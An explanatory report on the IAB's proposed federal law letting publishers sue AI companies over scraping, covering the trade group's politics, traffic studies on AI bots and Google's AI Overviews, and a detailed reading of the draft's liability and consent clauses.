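# The IAB's proposed federal law to make AI companies pay publishers

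## What did the IAB propose, and what led to it?

The AI Accountability for Publishers Act is a draft US federal law that would let publishers sue when software copies their web pages without consent to build AI systems or produce AI-written summaries. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the main American trade group for digital advertising, released the draft on 2 February 2026 and began looking for a member of Congress to sponsor it.

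### The IAB and the advertising-funded web

The IAB started in 1996 as a group for online publishers only. American internet advertising then had revenue of about $260 million a year and no common standards, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026); by 2024 annual revenue had reached $258.6 billion. The IAB later admitted advertisers, agencies and technology companies. It now has more than 700 members, according to the press release that accompanied the draft (IAB, 2026). An affiliated body, the IAB Tech Lab, writes technical standards for the industry.

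The member list in the IAB (2026) annual report for 2025 includes the publishers The New York Times Company, News Corporation, Hearst and Condé Nast, as well as Google, Meta, Amazon Ads, Microsoft Advertising, Walmart and The Home Depot. It does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity, whose main business is AI. Under the draft, some members could be plaintiffs and others defendants.

The publishers on that list give their articles away, and the advertisers pay to appear next to them, so a site's income rises and falls with its number of visitors. Bots, which are programs that fetch web pages automatically, have long been part of this business. Search engines build their indexes from pages copied by crawlers, bots that go from page to page. Publishers generally accept that copying because search engines send them readers.

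Scraping means copying content from websites with bots. A publisher can object to it in robots.txt, a public file that lists which pages bots may fetch. The file doesn't block bots, and obeying it is voluntary unless a law or contract says otherwise. Digiday's *WTF is the IAB's AI Accountability for Publishers Act* cites a count by TollBit, a company that tracks bot traffic, of nearly 40 scraping services for AI and business developers, all of which ignore robots.txt.

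AI companies put scraped pages to two main uses. The first is training, in which a developer adjusts an AI model by running it over large amounts of text or other data. The second is retrieval, in which a system fetches pages to answer a user's question. Both can contribute to AI summaries, which are answers that an AI system writes from other people's pages. A reader who uses a summary instead of visiting those pages benefits from reporting the publisher paid for, but doesn't see the publisher's advertisements.

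When publishers sue AI companies for copyright infringement, the companies claim fair use, the defence in section 107 of the US Copyright Act that permits some copying without permission. MediaPost's *IAB Unveils Draft Bill Aimed At AI Scraping* gives the examples of excerpting a book in a review and digitising books so that people can search them. The IAB wanted publishers to be able to sue without facing that defence.

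### Cohen's speech

David Cohen, the IAB's president and chief executive, presented the draft in the keynote at the group's Annual Leadership Meeting in Palm Desert, California. "Free riding isn't just unfair. It's stealing," he told several hundred advertising executives, according to Axios' *Ad lobby seeks law to protect publishers from AI scraping*. In a written statement, he called the scraping of publishers' content "an existential crisis".

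Cohen argued that publishers made most of what AI companies train on, and that advertisers largely paid for it. AI companies, he said, now take this material, often without paying, and use it to make products that keep readers away from the publishers' sites. If this continues, he predicted, few ad-supported publishers of any kind will be left in a few years, apart from a handful of premium titles that live on subscriptions. AI companies would suffer too, he argued, because they would have less good material to summarise and poorer data to train on. He described an internet splitting into a human web and an "agentic" one, in which AI agents act on people's behalf, and urged the industry to protect the human web.

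The statement gives no figures for the prediction, and not everyone at the meeting shared its tone. On a panel the day before, Lisa Ryan Howard, the global chief revenue officer of Hearst's magazines, compared the arrival of AI with that of social media and called it "something that is manageable", as long as publishers stayed focused on their audiences and gave them high-quality experiences. She also said that publishers must find other sources of income, such as events and commerce. The IAB itself forecast at the meeting that American advertising spending would grow by 9.5% in 2026, according to *The Biggest Announcements from the IAB 2026 Annual Leadership Meeting* (Vieira, 2026), written for the IAB's British counterpart. But the ten largest companies take 80.8% of US digital advertising revenue, according to figures in PPC Land, so a mid-sized news site can still do badly in a year when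 the industry grows.

Cohen cited local news as a precedent. In the mid-2000s, advertising money moved to technology platforms, thousands of local outlets closed, and whole areas became "news deserts". This shows how quickly an advertising-funded business can shrink, but it is a weaker argument for the proposed law. By Cohen's own account, local papers lost their advertisers to the platforms. That did not require anyone to copy an article, so a right to sue over copying would not have brought the money back.

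Today's online publishers stand to lose readers first, unlike publishers in the earlier shift, though they may also lose advertisers as those publishers did. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that advertisements in ChatGPT were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after their launch. Some of the platforms that profited from the earlier shift are now among the IAB's biggest members. Cohen has since drawn the parallel more calmly. At the 2026 Cannes Lions advertising festival, he said in Beet.TV's *IAB's David Cohen* (2026) that AI was disrupting the internet much as the internet had disrupted traditional media 30 years before.

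Cohen acknowledged that some publishers can afford to sue AI companies, but he expected the cases to last for years, with different courts reaching different answers before the Supreme Court settled the question. Michael Hahn, the IAB's general counsel, told Digiday that the wait would be five years and that by then "the damage will be done".

The early rulings do show disagreement. In 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California considered whether fair use covers training AI models on books. As MediaPost reports, William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the facts of the case, but thought training on copied works would be unlawful in most cases.

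With a statute, publishers would still have to bring cases, and judges would have to interpret terms that no court had yet applied. The IAB's argument must be that these cases would be simpler than the old ones because they would not involve a fight over fair use. The Current's *The battle between news publishers and AI bots is heating up* (2026) quotes David Nyurenberg of the agency InterMedia Advertising, who called the effort "materially late". He compared it to the action against Google's monopoly, which he thought came only after the damage was irreversible.

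### From the open web to a bill

A year earlier, Cohen had asked for something much milder. In his January 2025 keynote, which had the theme "open", he called on advertisers to support the open web, partly by putting money into quality journalism. According to MediaPost's *Ad Industry Must Stay 'Open' To Save The Web*, the law he pressed for then was a national privacy statute, and he brought up AI mainly to ask how advertising works if one person's AI agent deals with another's.

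Axios' *Ad lobby calls on advertisers to "save the open web"* (2025) reported that Cohen also thought AI companies would be the IAB's next source of new members, and that he had met Perplexity earlier that month and expected it to join soon. Perplexity's absence from the 2025 list suggests that recruiting it took longer than he expected.

In between, the Tech Lab tried to create a technical standard for AI companies to pay for the pages they take. In June 2025 it announced a framework called the LLM Content Ingest API, and in August it set up a working group on "content monetization protocols". Unlike a law, such a standard works only if AI companies choose to adopt it. Digiday's *The coalition of the willing (and unable)* reported that more than 80 media executives met in New York under the Tech Lab's banner to discuss how to block AI scraping, and that Google and Meta sent people but OpenAI,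 Anthropic and Perplexity did not. Publishers came away unsure whether those three would ever take part.

On 15 January, a few weeks before the IAB's 2026 meeting in Palm Desert, Andy Batkin complained on LinkedIn that the agenda did not contain "A SINGLE session on helping publishers generate NEW revenue". Batkin, who describes himself as a founding member from 1996, wrote that the IAB was created to serve publishers but was ignoring a threat to their existence. He invited companies with something to offer publishers to come to Palm Desert anyway and set up their own stage.

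Batkin has a commercial interest, since his company, Duration Media, sells advertising technology to publishers and is an IAB member. If he meant that the meeting had no room for publishers at all, his charge was slightly too strong. PPC Land (2026), which covered his post sympathetically, notes that the programme included a workshop called "Publishing Through the AI Disruption", although the workshop dealt more with protecting traffic and the Tech Lab's payment protocols than with new income. But he was not alone in complaining. AdExchanger's *The IAB Tech Lab Publisher Protocol for 2026* describes "an uproar on LinkedIn" among publishers and the technology companies that serve them, who felt that the agenda had too much about the future and too little about how to earn money this year.

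There is no evidence on the record that the complaint prompted the bill, although the timing would fit. Batkin's post came only 18 days before the speech, and Cohen says the IAB had been discussing AI's effect on publishers with its larger members for about two years. The draft also would not have satisfied the critics, who wanted revenue in the first quarter of 2026, because a bill without a sponsor could not provide any by then.

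### Who approved it

The IAB has members on both sides of the proposal. In an interview after the speech, published as AdExchanger's *IAB CEO David Cohen* (2026), Cohen said the IAB did not go to its membership beforehand "to tell them exactly what was happening". It talked to the chair and vice chair of the board "and got their blessing". He said he would be "really shocked" if the members were surprised, given the conversations they had been having.

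He did not name the two officers. On Sunday 1 February, the day before the speech, the IAB announced Alison Levin of NBCUniversal as its chair for 2026 and Alan Moss of Amazon Ads as vice chair, as MediaPost's *IAB At 30 Names Alison Levin Chair, Alan Moss Vice Chair* reported. In 2025 the chair had been Shenan Reed, head of media buying at General Motors, and Levin had been vice chair. Levin was therefore presumably consulted in either case, but it is unclear whether the other officer was Reed or Moss. If it was Moss, a senior figure from one of the large technology companies had approved the draft.

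Either way, two officers agreed to it without a vote by the 700 member companies, which is a reason for caution in describing the bill as the position of the American advertising industry. Digiday took Google, a member, to be the obvious target of one clause, which penalises bots that mix searching with scraping. Cohen has defended large companies against Congress before. In May 2022, when senators introduced a bill to stop digital advertising companies from owning the tools for both buying and selling advertisements, he objected in a statement from the IAB (2022) that it was "intended to punish a few companies" and would hurt everyone else.

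### What the draft would create

The IAB, a lobby with no power to make rules, released the text of a proposed law and then took it to congressional offices. Within a day, Cohen said, two senators' staffs had asked to talk.

IAB's *AI Accountability for Publishers Act* (2026) would create a right to sue in federal district court for unjust enrichment, the legal principle that someone who gains unfairly at another's expense must give the gain back or pay for it. The bill sets no fee, tariff or compulsory licence, and it gives no agency the job of collecting money. Accounts of the bill often describe it more directly, as a duty to pay. Cohen's own slogan was "you take my content, you pay for it", and AdExchanger wrote that the bill would require companies that train on publishers' content to pay for it.

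Publishers would therefore have to detect the bot, show that it took their content without consent, and win a lawsuit. Hahn told Digiday that the main deterrent is treble damages, or three times the loss, which the draft reserves for operators who disguise their bots, blur the line between search and scraping, or ignore robots.txt. An AI company could avoid liability by accepting and following a website's published licensing terms, which the draft counts as consent. It would then pay the publisher's asking price, or one that the two sides negotiated with a possible lawsuit in mind.

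## Is AI scraping an existential threat to publishers?

Cohen predicted that few ad-supported publishers would be left in a few years. For scraping to cause that, bots must be taking more from publishers, people must be visiting publishers less, and the scraping, or the AI summaries that depend on it, must be the reason. Bots are taking far more than they did at the start of 2025. Search engines are sending most publishers fewer readers, although the typical loss is much smaller than the well-known ones. The best studies show that Google's AI summaries take a large share of clicks from the sites listed below them. This evidence falls far short of showing that most ad-supported publishers will close, and there is very little evidence about the harm from AI training.

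### What the bots take

Bots now make more than half of all requests for web pages. Cloudflare counts the requests that pass through its network, which handles traffic for more than 20% of the web. In June 2026, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, put the bots' share at 57.5%, according to *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (Elbeyoglu, 2026). In March, he had not expected bots to reach half before the end of 2027 (Fortune, 2026).

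Most of these bots have nothing to do with AI, though. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, attributes 6.3% of all requests that month to AI bots and 35.0% to people. Crawlers that serve both search and AI, such as Google's, made another 4.0%, and non-AI bots made nearly all the rest.

TollBit compares visits by AI bots with visits by people on the websites in its network, many of which belong to publishers. It counted one AI visit for every 200 human visits at the start of 2025, one for every 50 by the second quarter, and one for every 31 by the last quarter, as Digiday reported. TollBit sells publishers a paywall that charges bots for entry, so it benefits from alarming figures. Even so, the figures may understate AI traffic. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) explains that many newer tools load pages through an ordinary browser, so their visits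 look human in a site's logs and are counted that way.

AI bots' activity is also shifting from training toward retrieval and search. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls on TollBit's sites fell by about 15% and visits by retrieval bots rose by about 33%, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. National news sites already received almost five retrieval fetches for every training fetch in the second quarter, presumably because a model's training data can't include today's news. The shift came later on Cloudflare's much broader network. Elbeyoglu reports that training reached 52.6% of AI-bot requests in June 2026 and then fell to 41.5% by November, while crawling for AI search rose from 2.6% in January to 11.6%. News and media sites received only 8.0% of AI-bot requests in November, compared with 35.9% for shopping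 sites.

Cloudflare also publishes a crawl-to-refer ratio, which is the number of pages a company's bots fetch for each visitor its products send back. Elbeyoglu gives these values:

| Company | Pages fetched per visitor, January 2026 | Pages fetched per visitor, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Microsoft | 35 | 37 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 486 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 1,493 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 4,512 |

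These figures vary for reasons that may have little to do with how publishers fare. Cloudflare counts a visitor only if the browser passes on a referrer, a line naming the site the person came from. ChatGPT's links apparently stopped sending one in October. Among visits to SEOmator's site that ChatGPT had tagged, 656 of 1,308 carried its referrer in September, but only 1 of 1,241 did in November. Visits from Claude's app don't carry one either. Search Engine Journal collected seven published values for Anthropic, all credited to Cloudflare, from a span of about 13 months. They ranged from 2,237 to 70,900.

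The choice of websites matters at least as much. In June 2025 Cloudflare counted about 14 Google crawls for each visitor Google sent, but TollBit, whose network has more publishers, counted 312 visitors for every 100 Google crawls that quarter. Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show how many people who read an AI answer would otherwise have come to a publisher's site. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest here. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that its tools for blocking bots create scarcity that publishers can use in negotiations, and that it is building a marketplace for publishers' content.

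AI bots sometimes break the rules that publishers set in robots.txt. In the second quarter of 2025, 13.26% of AI-bot requests on TollBit's sites broke these rules, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. TollBit's report for the first half of 2026, covered by PPC Land (2026), found that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites had reached forbidden pages. This is a share of fetchers and the earlier figure is a share of requests, so the two aren't directly comparable. ChatGPT-User, the bot that opens a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question, reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites whose robots.txt named it.

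TollBit counts every request to a page forbidden by a site's robots.txt file as a breach. OpenAI states in its documentation that the file may not apply when a person has asked for the page, and Perplexity takes the same view, but Anthropic says that all its bots obey the file. A low count doesn't prove that a bot complies, because it may have had few chances to break the rule. Only 9% of European sites forbid Anthropic's Claude-User, for example.

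### How many readers have gone

Publishers' traffic depends mostly on Google. It supplied 84.1% of the outside visitors to TollBit's sites in the second quarter of 2025, while AI apps supplied about 0.1%. Visits from Google to a fixed group of those sites fell by 9.17% between July 2024 and June 2025. In a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade body for premium publishers, the median publisher received 10% fewer visits from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year before, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026).

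Total human visits have been less steady. They fell by 9.4% on TollBit's sites between the first and second quarters of 2025, rose by 1% in the third and fell by 5% in the fourth. Together, those changes amount to a loss of about 13% in nine months. If that pace continued, visits would halve in just under four years. This is a crude projection, since TollBit's network keeps changing and the figures aren't seasonally adjusted, but it is the closest match in the data to Cohen's "few years". It would leave publishers with half their readers, and though some could survive that, many could not.

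Income has fallen too, but by less. British digital publishers' revenue was down 4.6% in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Media Leader. The Association of Online Publishers, which supplied the figure, called the drop the "first tremors of an earthquake" and blamed it on steep declines in visits from search.

The most frequently cited cases are much worse. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff. UCLA Anderson Review reported that Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026, citing the "decimation of search traffic". The music site Stereogum blamed Google's summaries for a 70% drop in its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D shut down after losing 90% of its traffic.

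These losses are real, but the explanations come from the publishers themselves, and sites with small losses rarely make the news. The Business Insider figure also covers a period that starts seven months before ChatGPT's release and two years before Google began showing AI summaries to all its American users. It doesn't show how much of the fall came after either event.

### What AI summaries do to clicks

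Google places AI summaries, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary links in its search results. An early Pew Research Center study examined the browsing of about 900 American adults in March 2025. Of them, 58% made at least one search that month that produced a summary. The click-through rate was 8% on results pages with a summary, about half the rate on pages without one, according to Spokes Wiki's *Pew Research — AI Overviews suppress clicks*.

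Pew, unlike TollBit and Cloudflare, sells nothing in this market. But its study compared different searches, and Google decides which searches get a summary. If Google mostly summarises answers to simple factual questions, people might have clicked less on those pages even without a summary. According to PPC Land, Google made similar objections to the early studies, saying they used the wrong time frames and skewed sets of queries.

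An experiment has since addressed that problem. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 Americans install a Chrome extension for two weeks in January and February 2026 and randomly assigned them to groups. The extension left Google's pages unchanged for one group. For another, it removed each AI summary and moved the other results up so that nothing looked missing.

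About 42% of searches triggered a summary. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, while people whose summary the extension had removed clicked on 0.61. The summary therefore reduced clicks to the sites below it by 38%. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the summary caused the drop. The two researchers wrote in ProMarket that in a revised version the drop is 39.8%, and searches that end without any click are 34.5% more common with a summary.

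Google argues that summaries make searching easier and so may lead people to search more, which could make up for fewer clicks per search. In the experiment, people with and without summaries searched equally often, and those without them rated their searches no worse. It is therefore unclear how users benefited from the summaries that reduced publishers' clicks.

The 38% applies only to searches with a summary. If other searches bring in as many clicks as the summarised ones would have without a summary, the loss over all Google searches is about 16%. The loss could grow if Google shows summaries more often or steers people towards AI Mode, its chatbot-like version of search. Agarwal and Sen sent another group to AI Mode for every search, and those who kept using it clicked on publishers' links even less. But so many of the group dropped out or found ways round the extension that this result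 is only suggestive.

The sample was also limited to desktop users recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. In their registration of the trial, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, the researchers planned for about 1,500 people. They had 1,065, of whom 28% were due to be assigned to AI Mode, which leaves roughly 770 for the main comparison. The results cover all websites together, so they don't show whether news sites lose more or less than shops or encyclopaedias.

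*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimated how Google's AI Overviews affected visits to Wikipedia. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until 2025. The study compared monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles and their German versions, and to about 530,000 English articles and their French versions, between December 2023 and December 2024. A change in search everywhere should have affected all the versions similarly, but visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month.

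That is much smaller than 38%, partly because the average includes readers and searches that were shown no summary. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole effect fell on American readers, their visits from search dropped by about 13%, close to the roughly 16% that the experiment implies. Compared with Japanese articles, traffic to the English ones fell by 16.53%, but that comparison covers a shorter period and uses a less similar audience. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat it only as support for the direction of the effect.

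The comparison lacked random assignment, so some other event in 2024 may have reduced readership of English Wikipedia but not of the other editions. Wikipedia also carries no advertising, but it is one of the sources that AI summaries cite most, and those citations did not bring back enough readers to make up for the loss.

### Publishers that blocked the bots

If scraping drives readers away, publishers that block AI bots might expect to do better. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, tested this on 30 large newspaper sites, about three-quarters of which told AI bots not to crawl them from mid-2023 onwards. They compared weekly visits to each site after it blocked the bots with visits to sites that had not yet blocked them or never did.

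The publishers that blocked bots lost about 7% of their visits within six weeks (confidence interval roughly 1% to 13%). Some of the lost visits could have been the bots' own, so the researchers repeated the analysis on a panel of American households whose browsing the company Comscore records. The estimate was about the same but less certain, ranging from a 14% loss to a 2% gain. Visits to these publishers had not been falling before they blocked bots, and tests with made-up blocking dates found no comparable drop. After about 20 weeks, however, the loss was no longer statistically significant, and sites ranked 101st to 500th in size showed no loss.

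It is hard to say why blocking would do this. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blockers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But blocking a training crawler can only affect models trained later, and chatbots sent publishers very few visitors at the time. A 7% loss in six weeks seems a lot for that mechanism.

Even taken at face value, the result doesn't show that publishers gain from scraping in general. When only one newspaper blocks scraping, AI systems remain free to answer from its competitors' work, which they wouldn't be if they needed every publisher's consent. Blocking through robots.txt also doesn't guarantee that the copying stops. The main analysis ends in May 2024, just before Google's summaries reached all its American users. The study does weaken the idea that blocking alone brings readers back. A publisher that won its case and had its pages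 removed from AI systems might face the same loss of visibility.

### Why training needs separate evidence

An AI Overview draws on pages that Google finds for a reader's question, and it appears when the reader might have clicked on one of them. The experiment shows that this loss of clicks can be measured. Training happens long before anyone asks a question. It can harm a publisher if the finished model answers without retrieving any pages and the reader never looks further, or if the publisher could have sold a licence and didn't. Only the first of these harms would show up in traffic.

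Agarwal and Sen removed summaries from people's screens but didn't change how any model was trained, so their 38% figure is evidence only about summaries. A ban on training would not necessarily restore the lost clicks, because a company could still fetch the pages and summarise them with a model trained on other material.

The closest evidence on training comes from ChatGPT's first months, when it could not search the web and answered from what it had learned in training. Lyu and colleagues (2025), cited in Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's review, found that among popular and recently created Wikipedia articles, those most similar to ChatGPT's output lost more readers after its launch than the others did. Other researchers found that people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, after the launch.

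These studies show that a trained model can replace visits to a website. But a model trained without Wikipedia might have learned the same facts elsewhere and reduced visits just as much. Measuring how training on one publisher's pages affects that publisher would require comparing a model trained on those pages with one trained without them. None of these studies makes that comparison, which matters most for news publishers because they often report the same events as their competitors.

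### Other explanations, and who loses most

Publishers began losing visitors before AI Overviews arrived. Visits to the 30 newspapers in Zhao and Berman's sample dropped moderately in early 2023, mainly because fewer people came directly, by typing the address or using a bookmark. Search visits held steady until May 2024. ChatGPT may have contributed to the early drop, but so may readers' changing habits, and the timing alone can't separate their effects.

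Google changed how it ranks search results in August 2024, three months after it launched AI Overviews in the United States. Either change could explain why a particular site lost search visits that autumn. But a ranking change moves visits from some sites to others, so it explains one site's collapse better than a general decline among publishers.

Social networks can also send publishers fewer readers. But on TollBit's sites, Google's share of outside visitors fell from over 90% to 84.1% in the year to mid-2025, so the combined share from other sources rose. Social media's retreat therefore probably wasn't the main cause of that year's loss. Weak advertising can reduce a publisher's income even if its readership holds steady, so the 4.6% fall in British revenue is not a reliable measure of AI's effect. None of these factors explains the gap in the experiment, since random assignment exposed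 both groups to the same rankings, social networks and advertising.

Losses differ widely by subject. Between the first and second quarters of 2025, human visits to lifestyle sites on TollBit's network fell by 45%, while AI visits rose by 43%. National news sites lost 10% of their human visits. Consumer technology, sport, health and shopping sites gained human visitors over the same period, though AI visits grew faster in many of these categories. Padilla and colleagues (2025), also covered in Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's review, found that people who take up chatbots browse smaller websites less. In the experiment, the three highest-ranked results lost the most clicks, so the years of work publishers put into ranking high on Google are now worth less.

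Some sites do better. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Reddit communities got more comments, from more people, after exposure to AI Overviews. Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google, and the summaries often cite it. ChatGPT also sends visitors at a higher rate to publishers with OpenAI licensing agreements, according to TollBit, although those may be the publishers that people already trust.

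Large newspapers have not behaved as if they were about to close. Zhao and Berman found that they advertised no fewer editorial jobs after ChatGPT's launch, and that the share of new postings for such jobs rose. The papers also added interactive features, which AI systems can't easily reproduce. This fits the view of Hearst's Lisa Ryan Howard, who called the change manageable at the IAB's meeting. Howard sells advertising for a company with many well-known magazines, and so has an incentive to sound calm. But a fall of about 10% in search visits probably is manageable for a publisher of that size. It would be more serious for a travel blog that gets nearly all its readers from Google.

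### Is it local news again?

Hahn, the IAB's general counsel, made the same comparison with local news as Cohen, but focused on traffic. He told Digiday that more bots and fewer people could leave publishers like "the desert that exists for local media". In both cases, publishers depended on a source of income that somebody else could take away. But the same kind of desert is less likely. When a town's only newspaper closes, there may be nobody else to report on the council. The sites with the largest losses so far cover subjects such as lifestyle, travel and music, where readers have plenty of alternatives, even if they lose something with each closure.

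The loss of visits may also be easier to reverse than local papers' loss of advertising. Advertisers left because they preferred what the platforms offered, and they had little reason to return. In early 2026, more than a year and a half after Google launched summaries across the United States, people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment who saw none still clicked through to websites and were just as satisfied with their searches. If publishers survive long enough, a change to Google's results page could therefore bring back many of the lost visits.

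## What does the draft bill say?

The wording of the IAB draft follows an earlier Senate bill so closely that the IAB must have worked from it. That bill, the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (S. 2367), would let individuals sue anyone who exploits their personal data or copyrighted works without consent. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in July 2025. The IAB rewrote it for publishers, and some of the draft's stranger passages are left over from the Senate bill.

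### Who would be liable

Section 3(a) of the IAB draft applies to anyone who "deploys or controls a bot", or has someone else deploy one, to exploit a site's copyrighted content without "express, prior consent". The bot's owner is liable if the visit results in the training or operation of a generative AI system, in a summary or other substitute for the content, or in an unauthorised use that breaks the site's terms of service. A generative AI system is one that produces text, images or other media in response to a prompt.

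"Operation" is probably the broadest word in the section. A chatbot operates whenever it answers a question, so a company that fetched an article to answer one would be liable even if the answer were one line that nobody would read instead of the article. The clause on summaries and substitutes therefore adds little. If Congress removed "operation", publishers relying on that clause would have to show that the output summarised or replaced their pages.

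The clause on terms of service is narrower than it looks, because the draft defines exploiting content as training a generative AI system on it or using it to produce output with one. A price-comparison site that scrapes shops against their terms, without any generative AI, should fall outside it. Read this way, though, the clause covers almost nothing that the others don't, and judges usually try to give every clause of a statute some effect. They might apply it to a scraping service that collects pages for AI companies in breach of a site's terms, before anyone has trained a model on them.

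The clause also applies whether or not the bot's owner agreed to the terms, which is often the main dispute in contract cases. Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that courts generally enforce terms that a visitor accepts by clicking a button or ticking a box. They are reluctant to enforce terms meant to bind anyone who browses a site, unless the visitor had notice of them. Most articles on the open web have no box to tick, so publishers would gain a good deal from a statute that doesn't require agreement.

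A company that hires a scraping service is liable along with the service, because the company "causes a third party to deploy a bot". It is much less clear whether the draft covers a company that buys or downloads pages someone else has collected, since that company didn't cause any bot to visit the site. S. 2367 would cover it, because that bill makes exploiting the material without consent a wrong whether or not a bot was involved. S. 2367 also adds liability for aiding and abetting. This may be a serious gap in the IAB's version, because one company can easily pass a collection of web pages to another.

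### The definitions that decide cases

The draft protects "covered content", which it defines as information or material that "identifies, relates to, describes, is generated by a person" and is protected by copyright under title 17 of the US Code. The grammar is broken because the IAB merged separate parts of the older definition in S. 2367. That bill covers either data about an individual or copyrighted works that an individual made, while the IAB draft covers only content protected by copyright.

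Articles, photographs and videos therefore qualify, but a football score or a share price doesn't, because copyright doesn't protect facts. The outcome is less clear when an AI summary takes the facts from an article but none of its wording. The article is covered content, and exploitation includes making any output "using any covered content", so the publisher would win on a literal reading. The AI company would reply that it used only the facts, which nobody owns. Many summaries of news stories use only the facts, so this question could decide a large share of cases.

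S. 2367 also protects works "regardless of whether the copyright has been registered". The IAB left those words out. The omission probably makes no difference, because copyright exists from the moment someone writes a work down. But American publishers must normally register a work before they can sue for infringement, and a news site publishes too many pages to register them all easily. Defendants are likely to argue that the IAB's bill requires registration too, and keeping the phrase would have ruled that argument out.

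Two smaller edits help publishers. S. 2367 describes generative AI as producing "novel" text and other media. The IAB deleted "novel" so that nobody can argue that a system that paraphrases other people's articles falls outside the definition. The IAB also added "model" and "algorithm" to the list of AI systems. Both texts take their basic definition of artificial intelligence from the U.S. Code (2024), which describes a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people.

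The draft bill defines a bot broadly in most respects. The definition covers crawlers, retrieval applications and any "user agent", a technical term that includes ordinary web browsers. An AI assistant that opens pages through a browser would therefore count as a bot, although publishers would have trouble proving its visits because they look like human visits in a site's logs.

The definition is limited to bots that take material from "a third-party source", which is a large restriction. If Meta trains a model on Facebook posts, it takes them from its own servers, so the draft seems not to apply. It would apply if another company's bot took the same posts. Digiday mentions a European Commission investigation into whether Google trains on YouTube videos without their creators' consent, and the draft also appears not to cover that practice. The restriction benefits Meta and Google considerably,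 and both are IAB members, but there is no evidence that they asked for it.

### Is consent opt-in or opt-out?

Some of the draft's language suggests an opt-in rule, under which a bot's owner needs permission before taking anything, and some suggests an opt-out rule, under which the owner may take whatever the site hasn't forbidden.

Consent can be a "clear, affirmative act", made in advance, by which someone agrees to the specific use of their content. A signed licence would qualify, and that is plainly opt-in. But a bot's owner also has consent if it accepts and complies with "any licensing or access terms" that the site provides. The draft gives robots.txt, which has always been an opt-out system, as an example of where to find those terms.

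The draft also mentions licensing terms based on XML, a format that software can read. It doesn't name a standard, but the description fits the RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025), which came out less than eight weeks before the draft. Under RSL, a site adds a line to robots.txt that points to a file of terms. These terms can forbid AI uses, charge for each fetch or require only credit and a link, and they can differ for training and retrieval.

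An AI company that kept to such terms would have consent under the draft, but hardly any news publishers offer them. IPTC's *RSL — License*, a count by a standards body for the news industry, found the line announcing RSL terms in the robots.txt files of 2 out of 502 publishers. They were Bild and The Guardian, neither of which is American. The count leaves out other ways sites can announce RSL terms, but including them probably wouldn't raise the number much.

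For everyone else, consent depends on whether a site has an ordinary robots.txt file and what that file allows. If the file forbids AI bots and a bot fetches the site's pages for training, the bot's owner has no consent of either kind and is liable. Damages triple because the bot ignored the file.

Now suppose a site's robots.txt file names GPTBot, the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data, and allows it in. OpenAI has followed the site's access terms and should have a defence. The publisher could object that letting a bot fetch a page isn't the same as letting its owner train on it. Koster, Illyes and colleagues write in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the technical standard for these files, that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". But the draft bill treats robots.txt as a possible source of consent, so the objection would probably fail when a site explicitly allows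 a bot whose purpose is well known.

The draft also raises the question of how a bot can "accept" anything. Chang and He (2025) argue in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* that a site makes an offer by publishing its robots.txt file, and a company accepts by conduct when it sends a bot that reads the file and then takes the pages. They concede that only litigation can settle whether this makes a contract. The draft doesn't require a contract, but a court could use the same idea to decide what acceptance means.

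If a site has no robots.txt, the technical standard lets a crawler fetch anything. Copyright law has leaned the same way. Chang and He discuss the 2006 case *Field v. Google* and conclude that courts in effect expect a site to forbid bots in robots.txt if it wants to avoid giving them an implied licence. Under the IAB draft, by contrast, the bot's owner would be liable, because the site has published no terms for the bot to accept and has not affirmatively consented. Damages wouldn't be tripled for ignoring robots.txt, because the site doesn't have one.

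Most websites don't fit neatly into any of these cases. The Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025) chapter, based on a crawl of millions of sites, found that about 85% have a robots.txt file and 13% have none. Only about 4.5% name GPTBot. Sites most commonly write general rules for all bots, usually with search engines in mind.

Suppose a file's only instruction is for every bot to stay off the login page. Under the technical standard, a bot may fetch whatever the file doesn't forbid. If that instruction counts as "access terms", an AI company complies by staying off the login page, and the draft becomes an opt-out law for much of the web. If it doesn't, the company is liable to nearly every site it has scraped that never mentioned AI.

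The opt-in reading seems better, although the IAB could have made this explicit in one sentence. The terms must govern the "exploitation" of content, which the draft defines as AI training and output, and a rule about a login page concerns neither. The draft also gives no effect to a general grant of access in a site's terms of service, so it would be odd to give effect to an even more general grant implied by a gap in robots.txt.

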